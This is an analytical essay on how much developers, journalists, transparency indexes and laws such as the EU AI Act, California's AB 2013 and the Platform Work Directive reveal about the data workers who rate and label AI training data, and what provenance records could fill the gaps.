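Reporting has uncovered facts that auditors would want, and companies have confirmed some of the most important ones. Journalists also have an advantage over many auditors because the developer does not choose or pay them, and they publish what they find. If reporting could serve the same purpose as an audit, it would be false that no other source replaces the hidden evidence, which is the fourth premise of the argument about secrecy.

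The people who talk to reporters are a small and unusual group. Business Insider had seven sources at xAI, which had about 1,000 workers. If 10% of a workforce has a serious grievance, and those people are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a journalist, they will make up about 53% of the sources. Workers who are afraid of breaking an NDA will be missing, whatever they think of the job. Leaked documents have less of this bias, because a rule's wording is the same whoever leaks it. But reporters choose which rules to print, and readers of an article about an 83-page document see mainly the strange ones.

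Luck also affects which companies the press exposes. Perrigo found OpenAI's Kenyan workers through an earlier story about Sama, the vendor that employed them, and called it the only outsourcing firm "that we know of" doing this work for ChatGPT. Scale AI and Surge came under scrutiny because they left files open. A vendor with stricter rules and better security would appear to have fewer problems. Scale AI and Surge both closed their files after reporters contacted them, so this kind of evidence may be getting scarcer.

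English-language outlets broke most of these stories, and none of the leaked guidelines came from a Chinese developer. Language doesn't always keep stories from coming out, since Swedish journalists exposed the work on Meta's glasses and Brazilian fact-checkers have described their use of ChatGPT. But a data worker who speaks only Malagasy has fewer reporters to turn to than an English speaker in Nairobi.

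The most detailed leaked guidelines date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released many models since. As soon as Meta's rules became public, the company said it was revising them. Old guidelines still help explain how a company approaches the work, but they don't reliably show what its workers are doing now.

Reporters also can't make anyone answer. Dawn's article reports that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. These statements can hardly both be true of the typical worker, and readers can't check either one. An auditor with payment records and a log of working time could check both for a sample of workers in a few days. Inc. could only print Surge's statement that its guidance was for internal research, whereas an auditor could ask for a list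 of the projects that used it.

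## What developers disclose by choice

Reporters would have less to uncover if developers published their guidelines and their data workers' pay. The best measure of how much developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, based on each company's main model at the time.

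No newer edition seems to have appeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still uses the 2025 results, which cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

### How the scoring works

Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data, and three of those are about data work. For its five largest sources of new human-generated data, a company should:

- name the sources, for example a vendor or an in-house team
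- provide the instructions it gave them
- state what the workers earn, which countries have at least 25% of them, and how it protects them.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. They wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4%. If each had randomly awarded points to 40% of the answers, they would have agreed on about 52% (0.4² + 0.6²), so the scoring was fairly consistent.

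All 13 companies could respond to their initial scores, and the responses raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19. The final scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into its replies. They also don't show whether the answers are true, because the researchers judged what companies disclosed without inspecting payrolls or contracts.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made several of the others stricter.

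### Who scored on data work

| Company | Data acquisition (12 points) | Data work (3 of the 12) | What it said about data workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 (100%) | 3 | It acquired no new human-generated data |
| AI21 Labs | 11 (92%) | 3 | An in-house team in Israel, with a salary range |
| Writer | 7 (58%) | 2 | A summary of instructions, but no knowledge of working conditions |
| Google | 4 (33%) | 0 | General principles for hiring data workers |
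| Meta | 4 (33%) | 0 | "Not disclosed" |
| Anthropic | 3 (25%) | At most 2 | It used labelling services and paid contractors |
| OpenAI | 1 (8%) | At most 1 | "Human trainers" provided some data |
| xAI, Mistral, Midjourney | 0 | 0 | Nothing that earned a point |

IBM received all three points on data work, but its score reveals little about that work. The *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, states that IBM acquired no new human-generated data for its Granite 3.3 model, so the questions about instructions and pay didn't apply.

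Human judgements could still have influenced Granite indirectly. IBM licensed data from Scale, and the Index counts human-generated data as "new" only if the company acquired it specifically to build the model. IBM also generated synthetic data with models from Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral scored zero on every question about how it built its 2025 model, and Microsoft declined to take part. An auditor would therefore learn little from the Index about whose judgements shaped those models.

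AI21 gave the most useful answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, its annotators work in Israel and earn between $60,000 and $150,000, presumably per year. They look for problems such as political bias and conspiracy theories, and when they rate an answer poorly, they write a better one. The scorers noted that this was a summary and not the exact instructions, but still awarded the point. A provenance auditor would need the full text, because an instruction to avoid bias means little without examples of what the company considers biased, as xAI's leaked manual showed.

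Writer, which sells AI to businesses, described freelance annotators who ranked answers with a rubric, and medical experts who checked that drugs matched diagnoses. It didn't name the companies that supplied these workers. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* also reports 20 million pairs of examples for this stage of training. At $1.30 each, the price that Banerjee and colleagues estimated for a human comparison, these would have cost $26 million. AI models probably produced many of the pairs, but Writer didn't say how many.

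A company can receive a full point even for an incomplete answer. The first indicator covers how a company acquires data, and the scoring notes count human preference judgements as one of the methods. AI21 received the point for a list of methods that left out people entirely, although it described its annotation team a few questions later. Meta also received the point. Its list left people out too, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, although Meta mentioned "annotation" in an answer about its computers.

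### Points for not knowing or not telling

The developer Writer earned its point on pay by stating that it was unaware of its suppliers' labour practices. Wan and colleagues explain that some information, such as a cloud company's energy use, belongs to another party, so a developer can earn a point by admitting that it lacks the information and naming who has it. The rule for data workers requires only the admission, so Writer earned the point without naming anyone.

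A company can also generally earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. AI21 answered two questions about licensed data with the same sentence about contractual secrecy. It scored 0 on the question about its suppliers' names and 1 on the question about what it paid them, because only the second question's scoring notes mention such contracts.

One argument for this exemption is that a company shouldn't have to break a contract to get a good score. Another is that an auditor who knows a contract is the obstacle can ask the parties to waive it. But developers help write their own contracts, so if the exemption applied to data work, a developer could insist on a clause requiring its vendor to keep everything secret and then earn a point by citing it.

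The 2024 edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), had a similar problem. Its scores on data labour had risen from 17% to 50% in about six months, but much of the increase came from Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind the coding model StarCoder, all of which said they used no data labour from outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36%, so these three must have received nearly full marks. Of the companies that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI also disclosed what those workers earned.

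A statement that there were no such workers is a disclosure, and an auditor could check it against invoices, but it adds nothing to what the public knows about the people who do this work. In 2025 IBM, AI21 and Writer together earned eight points on data work. Four were for describing workers or their instructions. The other four were for IBM's statement that it had acquired no such data and Writer's statement that it didn't know the workers' conditions.

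### Checkable statements and assurances

A statement is checkable if a particular record could show it is false. AI21's salary range is checkable because one payslip for $40,000 would contradict it. A promise of "fair" pay is only an assurance until the company defines "fair". The largest developers mostly offer assurances, or checkable statements that are too vague to be very useful.

| Developer | Statement | Could an auditor check it? |
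|---|---|---|
| Google | Its practices include paying workers above the local living wage | Only with hourly rates, unpaid time and the living-wage figures Google used |
| Anthropic | Its contracts require platforms to pay fairly and keep workers safe | The contracts, yes; fairness, only if they define it |
| OpenAI | "Human trainers" provided or generated some data | Yes, but it gives no numbers, countries or employers |
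| Meta | Outside vendors "enriched" its data | Yes, but it is equally vague |

Google's assurance is the most specific. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google follows guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. The guidance recommends a pilot before each project, clear instructions and pay above the local living wage. Google says it tried its policies on a few projects before introducing them across the company. It doesn't say whether they cover everyone who worked on Gemini, including the staff of vendors like GlobalLogic. Google has said that the employer is responsible for those workers' conditions.

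Google refused to name its sources of human-generated data, saying that details about training data help attackers manipulate it. This is plausible for vendors' names, because someone who knew which company rated Gemini's answers could try to get a job there and rate them dishonestly. But an attacker has no obvious use for the average wage in each country. The argument also applies only to publishing the details, not to showing them to an auditor in confidence. IBM, for example, let the audit firm Schellman examine its training data for certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, without releasing the data publicly.

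Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude 4, the document it published with the model, that some data came from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". In its system card for o3, OpenAI referred to data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Neither company named a vendor in these passages. Readers can tell from Anthropic's wording that outside companies were involved, but OpenAI's trainers could be employees, freelancers or a vendor's staff.

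The more recent card for Claude Opus 4.8 apparently goes further. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, a machine-written summary of the card, describes contracts that require data work platforms to provide fair pay and safe conditions wherever the workers live. An auditor could confirm the requirement by reading those contracts, but would need payrolls and interviews to find out whether the platforms obey it. The requirement also binds the platform, so an underpaid worker may have no right to enforce it and may never learn of it.

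Meta disclosed nothing about data workers for Llama 4. For Muse Spark, a 2026 model, Meta (2026) mentions "external vendor networks" in a training data summary prepared for the European Union. In its latest human rights report, Meta (2026) states that it reports separately on slavery and trafficking in its supply chains. A data worker paid $1.30 an hour could have many complaints that involve neither slavery nor trafficking.

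Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba overall scores of only 32 and 26 out of 100. Anyone can download their models' weights, but weights alone don't show who rated a model's answers.

### Why some companies disclose more

The high scorers on the Index show that a developer can publish a good deal about its data and stay in business. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that the differences in scores mainly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency, not industry-wide incentives.

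That conclusion leaves out a commercial reason. IBM, AI21, Writer and Amazon sell mostly to businesses, and on average they scored about five times as high as the other nine developers for disclosing how they built their models. A bank that buys a model may want to know what went into it before using it on customers' accounts. An IBM researcher quoted in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". Still, four companies are a small group, and one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that, like itself, sell to other businesses.

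The high scorers may also have had less to disclose. AI21 employs its annotators, so it can look up their salaries. A frontier developer that buys from many vendors would have to ask each for its pay rates, and some might refuse. But the Index covers only five sources, and a client as large as Google could contractually require its vendors to report the figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic each scored no more than three points on the 34 indicators about how developers build their models, which cover computing power, energy use and cost as well as data work. All three of Anthropic's points were for data acquisition. If dependence on human feedback were the main reason for frontier developers' low scores, they should have done better on the indicators unrelated to data work. This pattern suggests a general reluctance to reveal how they make their models, probably because of competition, more than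 a particular wish to hide data workers.

Stability AI and OpenAI set better precedents for a frontier developer. In 2022, OpenAI described its 40 InstructGPT contractors and how it chose them, and in 2024, Stability AI disclosed outside workers' wages. OpenAI now has far more competitors and probably many more data workers, so the same openness would harm its business more. That could justify withholding a new rubric, but hardly the number of workers in each country.

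Companies can also stop disclosing at any time. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the Index team contacted submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral took part in the first year but not the second. Even AI21, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, no longer disclosed how much computing power it used for training.

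## What the law requires developers and vendors to disclose

Developers can't opt out of laws as they can opt out of transparency indexes, but none of the main AI laws requires them to publish who rated their models' answers, which guidelines the raters followed or what they earned. AI laws mostly concern the data, and labour laws cover the workers without connecting them to any particular model.

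This table lists the legal duties most closely related to data work. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks. High-risk systems are AI products used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring.

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | From when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary | Developers of general-purpose models | The public | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | European Commission's AI Office, since August 2026 |
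| EU AI Act: technical documentation | The same developers, with an exemption for many open-source models | Officials, on request | The same dates | AI Office |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Companies that build the systems | Officials and certifiers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | The public | January 2026 | Nobody named in the law |
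| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms with workers in the EU | Officials and workers' representatives | December 2026 | National authorities and courts |
| EU due diligence directive | Very large companies | The public, and officials on request | July 2029 | National authorities |

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Article 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference comparisons and rubrics belong in it.

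The Commission's template lists "datasets labelled by humans commissioned by the provider" ("provider" is the Act's word for the developer) in section 2.6, a catch-all category for "other sources of data" that also includes old media the developer has digitised. The developer ticks a box to confirm that it used such data and then describes it. It doesn't have to name a vendor or give the number of workers, their countries, their instructions or their pay.

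The rules are stricter for other kinds of data. A large developer that collects text from the web has to list the top 10% of websites by amount of content taken. One that trains on another model's judgements has to name that model if it is on the market. So the developer has to name GPT-5.6 if that model picks the cautious answer about the father with violent moods, but can just write that people labelled some of the data if Amina in Nairobi picks it.

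A developer would probably list a ready-made set of comparisons bought from a vendor in a different section, which covers private datasets from third parties. The developer has to name these datasets only if they are "publicly known", so a company that has kept a dataset secret does not have to name it.

Developers report the size of their training data by choosing from three very broad ranges, so readers can't learn anything about human work from it either. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) add up to a billion tokens, which is 0.01% of 10 trillion. A developer with well over 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore tick the same box with or without those comparisons.

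This imbalance follows from the summary's purpose. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A novelist can use a list of websites to work out whether a developer copied her books. The Commission also wants to help researchers study a model's risks, and better information about data workers would help them do that. But the Commission doesn't list workers' rights among the interests the summary should protect.

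OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what one leading developer discloses under these rules. Its entry on human-made data is two sentences long, 40 words in total. OpenAI states that it "and our vendors create data to help our models improve" on many tasks, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on data about office work. The entry confirms that vendors were involved, which the phrase "human trainers" in the company's earlier system card did not. It doesn't mention anyone comparing or grading answers, and it doesn't name any vendor or country or give a headcount.

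OpenAI was also vague where the form requires names. It listed categories such as patent repositories and legal resources instead of websites, though it did name three of its own models as sources of synthetic data. If the Commission added a line for vendors' names, it might still have to force developers to fill it in.

### Documentation that only officials see

Developers of general-purpose models also have to prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this documentation must include "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Developers must also explain how they obtained and selected the data and how they detect biases.

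In ordinary language, the provenance of a comparison includes the company that supplied it, and curation includes throwing out votes that look careless. An official could reasonably expect a developer to document both. But a developer could write "human feedback from commercial vendors" and argue that it had stated the provenance. The passage does not mention guidelines, disagreement between workers, or pay.

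The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that OpenAI and many other developers have signed, gets slightly closer. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) explains how to meet the documentation duties and includes a standard form that covers the methods and resources a developer used to annotate its data. "Resources" could include people, though a developer might list only its software. Signatories also promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. That is much longer than vendors keep some of their own records, but the promise doesn't extend to the payrolls or task logs behind the form.

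An outside auditor can't read this documentation. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The rule is necessary because developers would otherwise fight every request, but it means the public learns nothing new even when a developer answers the AI Office in full.

Article 91 lets the Commission request any information beyond the standard documents that it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 91*). For instance, it could ask for a vendor's contract to check a statement about provenance. A request for hourly wages would be harder to justify, because the Act contains no duty about them. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts would have better access than any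 private auditor, but they would work for the Commission.

### Labelling records for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most explicit rules on labelling apply to high-risk systems. Article 10, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to have suitable practices for handling data, covering its origin and steps such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning". They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Annex IV lists labelling procedures among the contents of the technical file for these systems.

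Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants, and pays people to mark 20,000 old applications as strong or weak. The firm has to document where the applications came from and how people labelled them. If the tool ranked women too low, an official could ask for the labelling guidelines and check whether they penalised career gaps. This is close to what a provenance auditor would want, although the firm wouldn't have to record what the labellers earned.

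The duty is much weaker if the tool runs on another developer's chatbot. The recruitment firm didn't collect the comparisons used to train the chatbot, so it can't document them in detail. The chatbot's developer must give firms that build on its model some information about the data, but Annex XII, as published by the European Commission, again requires only the data's type, provenance and curation methods. The developer could pass on the same few words it wrote for the AI Office.

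The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, and they gave the AI Office new investigatory powers, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

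### Enforcement since August 2026

The prospect of fines appears to have made developers publish. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries in the required form, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start to enforce the rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

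The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought 20 were missing, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, was 80 found and 46 thought to be missing. If each summary covered one model, the share of models with a summary would have stayed at about two thirds (66% and then 63%). This comparison is rough because a summary can cover several models and the group may have searched more widely the second time.

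The missing compulsory summaries include those for IBM's Granite 4.1 and Writer's Palmyra X6, although both companies were among the most open with voluntary information in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Lab gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These grades cover the whole form, so they don't show how well a company described its data workers.

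The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and the access they give outside evaluators. It asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, about copyright. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

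In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a question about data workers. This may change, since the AI Office has been enforcing the Act for only four months and had urgent incidents to deal with. But its priorities so far match those of the Act, and no company seems to be in trouble for giving little detail in section 2.6.

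### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, they had to do this by 1 January 2026 for systems released since the start of 2022, and must do it again before each new release or major change. The law lists 12 types of information, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how it cleaned the data.

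If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". For the comparison about the father, this could be "which of two answers a rater preferred". The developer doesn't have to describe the rater or the rule against diagnosing absent people. It must also name the data's sources or owners, but it usually owns the data it commissions, so it could name itself rather than the vendor.

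OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions data workers only once, when it refers to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The o3 system card uses almost the same wording, so the law added nothing to what OpenAI already disclosed about these people. OpenAI doesn't describe any labels. The EU summary is short, but it is a better source on data workers because it mentions vendors.

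Anthropic's statement is more structured, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but it too mentions human evaluators only as a category. Anthropic gives somewhat more detail in a separate privacy notice, which says that human reviewers judge several answers to a prompt on "quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy". The notice doesn't explain how reviewers should weigh these criteria.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) refers to datasets "commissioned by Inflection AI". This may mean paid data work, but the phrase doesn't show who did it. Many other developers apparently waited to see what the large companies would post, and Goodwin expects them to copy the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they do, a brief mention of human trainers could become the standard disclosure.

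AB 2013 names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. Perkins Coie notes that a legislative committee expected enforcement under California's Unfair Competition Law. The state's attorney general can sue under that law, but private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the violation. An underpaid rater would find it hard to show that a vague disclosure caused such a loss. A competitor has a better chance, and Shen and colleagues suggest that competitors could have a reason to challenge false statements about training data, but a statement as general as OpenAI's contains little that anyone could prove false.

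### American safety laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to disclose anything about data workers. New York's RAISE Act also concerns safety frameworks and incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 looks more promising because it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an audit of a developer's safety framework will cover data work only if the framework mentions it. If a developer promises that trained biologists will grade its model's answers about dangerous viruses, the auditor might need to check who the graders were,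 but may have no reason to if the developer promises only to test the model. A developer that wants a simple audit therefore has an incentive to write as little as possible about who does its testing.

### The EU's rules for platform work

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work entirely online as well as delivery riders. It applies to platforms that organise paid work in the EU and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, wherever the company has its headquarters. Scale AI's platform Outlier seems to fit this description, and Mercor probably does too if it has contractors in Europe.

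Under Article 17, a platform has to give the authorities and workers' representatives:

- the number of people working through it, broken down by how active they are and by their contractual status
- its general terms and conditions
- the average hours and income of people who work on it regularly
- the intermediaries with which it has contracts.

Platforms must update most of this information at least every six months. The breakdown by activity would be especially useful, since vendors tend to advertise the number of people who have ever registered.

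How much the averages are worth to a labour auditor depends on whether national authorities make platforms count unpaid waiting time.

Platforms must also explain the automated systems they use to assign tasks, set pay or suspend accounts. noyb wants regulators to obtain similar information about Outlier. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive requires national law to presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. That could produce much better records, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that employers must have a system for measuring each employee's daily working time.

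EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so someone in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for the national law. The directive also covers only people who work in the EU. It protects someone who rates answers for Outlier in Madrid but not Amina, even if both work on the same model and that model is sold in Madrid.

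The directive does not require a platform to name its clients or reveal its guidelines. It gives labour auditors some of the most useful figures available, if an authority or a union shares them, but it gives provenance auditors almost nothing.

### Due diligence and the ILO

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could reach workers outside Europe. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains, act on what they find and report on it publicly. The EU has narrowed the directive to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Silva still expects it to cover Big Tech. It leaves out many vendors, which are far too small, and developers with few European customers.

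The revised directive also makes it harder to ask vendors questions. A company can request information from a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it can't reasonably get the information in another way. The rule protects small firms from excessive questionnaires, but it may also cover data work vendors with large contract workforces. Surge has only about 130 employees, and its roughly 50,000 contractors may not count towards the threshold. Still, a developer that wants to know what Surge's contractors earn should usually be able to justify asking Surge, because it has almost no other source besides the contractors themselves.

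Companies have to comply with the directive from July 2029. It might produce assessments like Microsoft's. According to Silva, Microsoft has already assessed the human rights effects of its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. Under the directive, a company that identifies such risks also has to act on them, and a national authority can check whether it did. But the directive is about preventing harm, so a company could comply fully without telling anyone which guidelines its vendors' workers followed.

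The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, decided in 2025 to draw up a convention on platform work, with final negotiations planned for June 2026. In a March 2026 report, Silva describes the agreement as still in development and hopes it will set minimum standards for data workers on platforms. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification often takes years. The United States, where most of the vendors on SOMO's map have their headquarters, has ratified very few ILO conventions. Ratification by Kenya or the Philippines would matter more to workers there, but only if those countries could enforce the rules against a platform that can easily move tasks elsewhere.

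### Two sets of records that don't connect

Shen and colleagues list the kinds of information that could be disclosed about where training data comes from, along with any laws that require each. They cite the AI Act and AB 2013 for how a developer collected its data, but no law for vendors, contracts or data workers' pay. Their list isn't a complete legal survey, and they overlook the mention of provenance in Annex XI, but they are right that neither law requires disclosure of vendors or pay.

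The platform directive covers pay but doesn't link the workers to a model. Suppose an auditor obtains both OpenAI's EU summary and Outlier's figures for Spain. The summary shows that unnamed vendors created data for GPT-6 Astra. The figures might show that 3,000 people in Spain worked on Outlier for an average of 15 hours a week. The auditor still couldn't tell whether any of those people had worked on GPT-6 Astra. The vendor's name would connect the two documents, but neither law requires anyone to disclose it to the auditor.

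One can reasonably argue for keeping the two kinds of law separate. Labour inspectors need to know whether Outlier pays properly, regardless of whose model the work is for. Officials who check a model's risks may not need to know what its raters earned. The separation causes trouble mainly when someone makes a claim about both pay and the model, for instance that well-paid doctors wrote a chatbot's medical rules. To check that claim, an official would need the guidelines from the developer and the payroll from the vendor, and would have to show that they covered the same work.

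### Can regulators simply demand the evidence?

A private contract is generally no defence against a lawful order, so workers' NDAs can't stop a regulator from obtaining guidelines if it has power over the company that holds them and knows what to request. NDAs still matter because few regulators have both that power and that knowledge.

Article 91 lets the AI Office request information from a developer but not from a vendor, so the office has to rely on the developer to collect the vendor's records. A Kenyan labour inspector can examine Sama's payroll, but has no obvious reason to request a rule about how a chatbot should discuss depression. European data protection authorities can demand information from both developers and vendors, as long as the GDPR applies and the question is about personal data. The authorities handling noyb's complaints could probably obtain Outlier's logs of a worker's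 activity, but perhaps not the guidelines the worker was reading.

American officials may be in the best position to obtain this information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Scale AI and Mercor all have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California's attorney general can subpoena any of them in an investigation of unfair business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can do much the same when it suspects deception. If a developer falsely advertised that doctors had written its medical rules, either office could demand the guidelines from the developer and the workers' qualifications from the vendor. The FTC has already sent OpenAI a 20-page demand with detailed questions about how it trained its models. The public learned of the questions from a leak, after The Washington Post obtained the document in July 2023. That is typical of such investigations,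 which can help a regulator without giving outside auditors anything to examine.

The Commission also has to know that a record exists, because its request must specify which information it wants. Even a request to Anthropic for every instruction given to the people training Claude would have missed Surge's list of websites if, as Anthropic said, it had never seen the list. Such a request could also miss a manager's answers in a vendor's chat channel. Records may also be gone by the time a regulator asks for them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests more than a year after the disclosure duty began, and Outlier deletes most screenshots after a week.

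Data workers know about many of these records, so NDAs matter even to a regulator with strong powers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers. One message naming a file or a chat channel could be enough for the Office to make a precise request. Once the Office knows what to demand, the worker's NDA can't protect the developer. But a worker who thinks the NDA forbids any contact with officials is unlikely to send that message.

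## Proposed provenance records and disclosure rules

Reformers have to decide what companies should record as well as what they should disclose, because regulators can't obtain records that nobody kept. Provenance is the recorded history of a piece of data, including who made it, when, under which instructions and for whom. Disclosure means giving such information to others, whether to the public or only to an auditor.

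A company can keep records of its data work without public disclosure, or the reverse. Any DeepMind team that wants to use data workers must fill in an application form for an internal review, according to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. These forms presumably describe many projects, yet Google earned no points for data work in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The company Writer earned one point by disclosing that it had no information about its suppliers' labour practices.

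### Forms for recording data work

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a form modeled on the sheets that describe how electronic components behave. A dataset's creators answer questions about it, including who collected the data, on whose behalf and for how much money. None of the questions covers the instructions that workers received, so a datasheet for the comparisons about the father with violent moods could say "crowdworkers, $15 an hour" and leave out the rule against diagnosing absent people. Gebru and colleagues state that they didn't intend datasheets to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains.

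*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) comes much closer to what a provenance auditor needs. Its questions cover the exact instructions, how the creators chose the workers and the platform, what the workers earned, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether the creators looked for patterns in disagreement. *Data Cards* (2022) has fields for the number of workers, their training and the average cost per task, which isn't the same as an hourly wage.

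The Partnership on AI, whose guidance Google says it follows, writes for companies that buy data work. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) recommends a living wage based on the full time a task takes. Its *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) suggests that developers check this by asking vendors whether they timed someone doing the task, including reading the instructions. Its *Transparency Template* (2024), a draft for public comment, lists what companies should report, including where workers live and what percentage of them are direct hires, contractors, a service provider's staff or platform workers. These figures would suit a labour audit well. The template also covers whether workers get instructions and how the company tests them, but it has no place for the text of the instructions.

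In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked data workers what they would want in such a record. The researchers spent two and a half years with two outsourcing firms, which they call Alamo (in Argentina) and Action Data (in Bulgaria), and held 33 interviews and five workshops. By November 2021, people in Syria were doing 90% of Action Data's projects through a partner organisation.

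In one workshop, three researchers from a Nordic university, who were clients of Action Data, played the part of the workers and wrote down what they would need to know. Their questions were about labels, difficult cases and precision. The real workers then added questions about how much they would earn and whether the data could harm the people in it or the people labelling it.

Workers at both firms wanted the record to name the client, describe the product their data would train, and log every change to the instructions with a date and a name. Those at Action Data also wanted it to show what a project paid, but to keep each person's earnings private. Action Data's managers liked written instructions because, with a dated record, a client couldn't add a requirement halfway through a project and claim it had always been there.

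A change log like this would be more useful to an auditor than a description of the finished dataset, because the rules may change several times during a project. But workers couldn't always read the records their employers already kept. Alamo's managers restricted access because clients asked for confidentiality, and Action Data shared its project database only with management and clients. As a result, the workers, who were the most likely to notice mistakes in these records, couldn't correct them.

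### Who fills in the forms

The best figures on use come from academic research. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract what papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 reported about human annotation. They found 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. For 90.4% of tasks, the papers explained how the researchers recruited workers, but they released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described the workers' training for 18.7%. The team searched for papers that mentioned annotation in their titles or abstracts, so the rates for the whole field may be lower.

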